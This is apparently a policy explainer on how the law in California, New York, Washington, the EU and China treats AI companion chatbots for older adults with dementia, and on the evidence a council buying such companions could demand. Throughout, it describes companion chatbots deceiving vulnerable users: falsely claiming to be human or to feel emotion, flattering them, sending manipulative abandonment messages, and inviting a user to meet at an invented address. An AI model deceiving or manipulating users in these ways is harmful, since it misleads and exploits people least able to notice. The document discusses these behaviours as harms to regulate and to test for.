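The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires an operator to give users a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. A human-sounding voice on the telephone might well meet that test, but a talking lamp probably would not, so its maker would probably owe no notice to a woman with dementia who thinks a lady lives inside it. The 2026 amendment kept the test. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but a user who never realises she was misled depends on somebody else to notice.

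**The EU AI Act** is better on paper. Article 5 bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the company did not intend this effect. But a regulator would have to show that a chatbot exploited a man's impairment, which is difficult if it might have flirted with any user. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that legislators did not design the article with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

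Under Article 50, providers don't have to tell users that a system is AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. However, under the Act's preamble, providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also meant for them. A company that sells a companion for dementia care would therefore find it hard to rely on what is obvious to a healthy adult. The maker of a general chatbot could do so more easily.

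Of these rules, only **China's measures** have an article on older users. It requires guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* describes a stricter draft that would have banned services that simulate older users' relatives. The ban might have outlawed a doll like Hyodol, which plays a grandchild, but the final article omits it. The fines are also small for a large company. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $30,000, even for harm to someone's life or health, though regulators can also suspend a service.

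American federal regulators have done less. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of their companion chatbots, especially for children. Just Security found that nearly a year later the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, published a discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy*, in November 2026.

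### Duties written for children

Legislators have given children much stronger protection. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human or capable of emotion, claiming a special understanding of the child, flattering excessively or discouraging breaks. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). New York's second companion law restricts twelve kinds of features for minors from 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act would also target designs likely to make minors emotionally dependent.

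Washington State, whose Medicaid programme pays for ElliQ, has a law on AI companions that takes effect on the same day as New York's. Just Security reports that the law's rules against manipulative tactics, such as messages that simulate abandonment, protect only minors. Few of the people who receive ElliQ through Medicaid are therefore likely to benefit from those rules.

Some of these duties would suit people with dementia unchanged, particularly the rule against claiming to be human or to have emotions, but others would harm them. New York restricts the use of personal information that a minor disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, repeats a Future of Privacy Forum example in which a chatbot may be unable to warn a child about peanuts because the child mentioned the allergy the day before.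 If the same rule covered older adults, a widow would have to tell the chatbot about her late husband again every day. California's default one-hour session limit would have interrupted Rose, the Sydney care-home resident who sometimes talked to Viv for two hours.

Parental control is the safeguard least suited to older adults, because an adult daughter usually lacks the legal authority over her mother that a parent has over a child. California lets operators either determine each user's age or give everyone most of the children's protections. If an operator checks ages, an 85-year-old woman with dementia can lose the protection of the ban on chatbots falsely claiming to be human.

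### When a companion is a medical device

American law generally treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Loneliness is not a disease, so a product sold only for companionship is normally not a medical device. The same software would probably count as one if the company marketed it as a treatment for depression. PARO has had device status since 2009. European law also includes products intended to monitor or predict disease. Alerts about a user's cognitive decline, such as those QuikTok sends to families, are therefore more likely to make a product a medical device than bingo or conversation.

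Device status requires a maker to meet safety and quality rules. It does not prove that the product relieves loneliness, so a buyer should still ask for a trial.

### A minimum evidence file

Public buyers do not have to wait for legislators, because they can refuse to buy. SB 1119 offers a useful model for them. It requires a risk assessment before an operator releases or substantially modifies a chatbot, an explanation of how the operator tested it, and an independent audit. A council buying companions for older people could demand a similar file:

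| Item | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Intended users | Results from people like those who will receive it, including people with dementia if they will |
| Benefit | A randomised trial against what the council could otherwise buy, reporting loneliness, human contact and false beliefs |
| Honesty | Transcripts of tests in which users ask whether it is human, loves them or can meet them |
| Consent | A script for asking, dates for asking again and a written role for relatives |
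| Crisis | Timed drills, day and night, with counts of missed and false alarms |
| Data and money | A list of what it records, infers and shares, and a ban on selling in conversation |
| Ending | A notice period, a named person to explain and funds to keep the service running until then |

If a companion gives no false answer in *n* independent honesty tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper 95% confidence limit). After 300 such tests, it could still claim to be human 1% of the time when asked. If 834 users, the number New York planned for ElliQ, each asked once a week whether it was human, that rate would mean about eight false answers a week. Bringing the limit below one a week would take just over 2,500 tests without a false answer. The company should run the tests on the version it will deliver, in both long and short conversations.

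Few companies could supply the full file of evidence today because good trials are scarce. A council could still run a small pilot if the evidence on honesty, consent and crisis handling is sound, and design it as a trial to provide the missing evidence.

In *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors* (Desai, 2026), the neuroscientist Allison Sekuler describes AI as a supplement to human connection and an imperfect substitute for it. After deployment, a council should check that the device remains a supplement by counting users' visits and calls at the start, after three months and then twice a year, and comparing them with those of people still waiting for one. Someone independent of the company should ask users whether they still want the device and what they think it is, and interview those who gave it back. The company should report every serious incident within days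 and repeat the honesty and crisis tests before each major update.

The contract should state which failures will stop the programme. If the companion falsely claims to be human once, the contract might require a correction within a week, but if it invites a user to meet at an invented address, the council should suspend it for everyone that day. Staff would then have to visit or telephone the users who had come to rely on it, so the council needs to know who they are beforehand.
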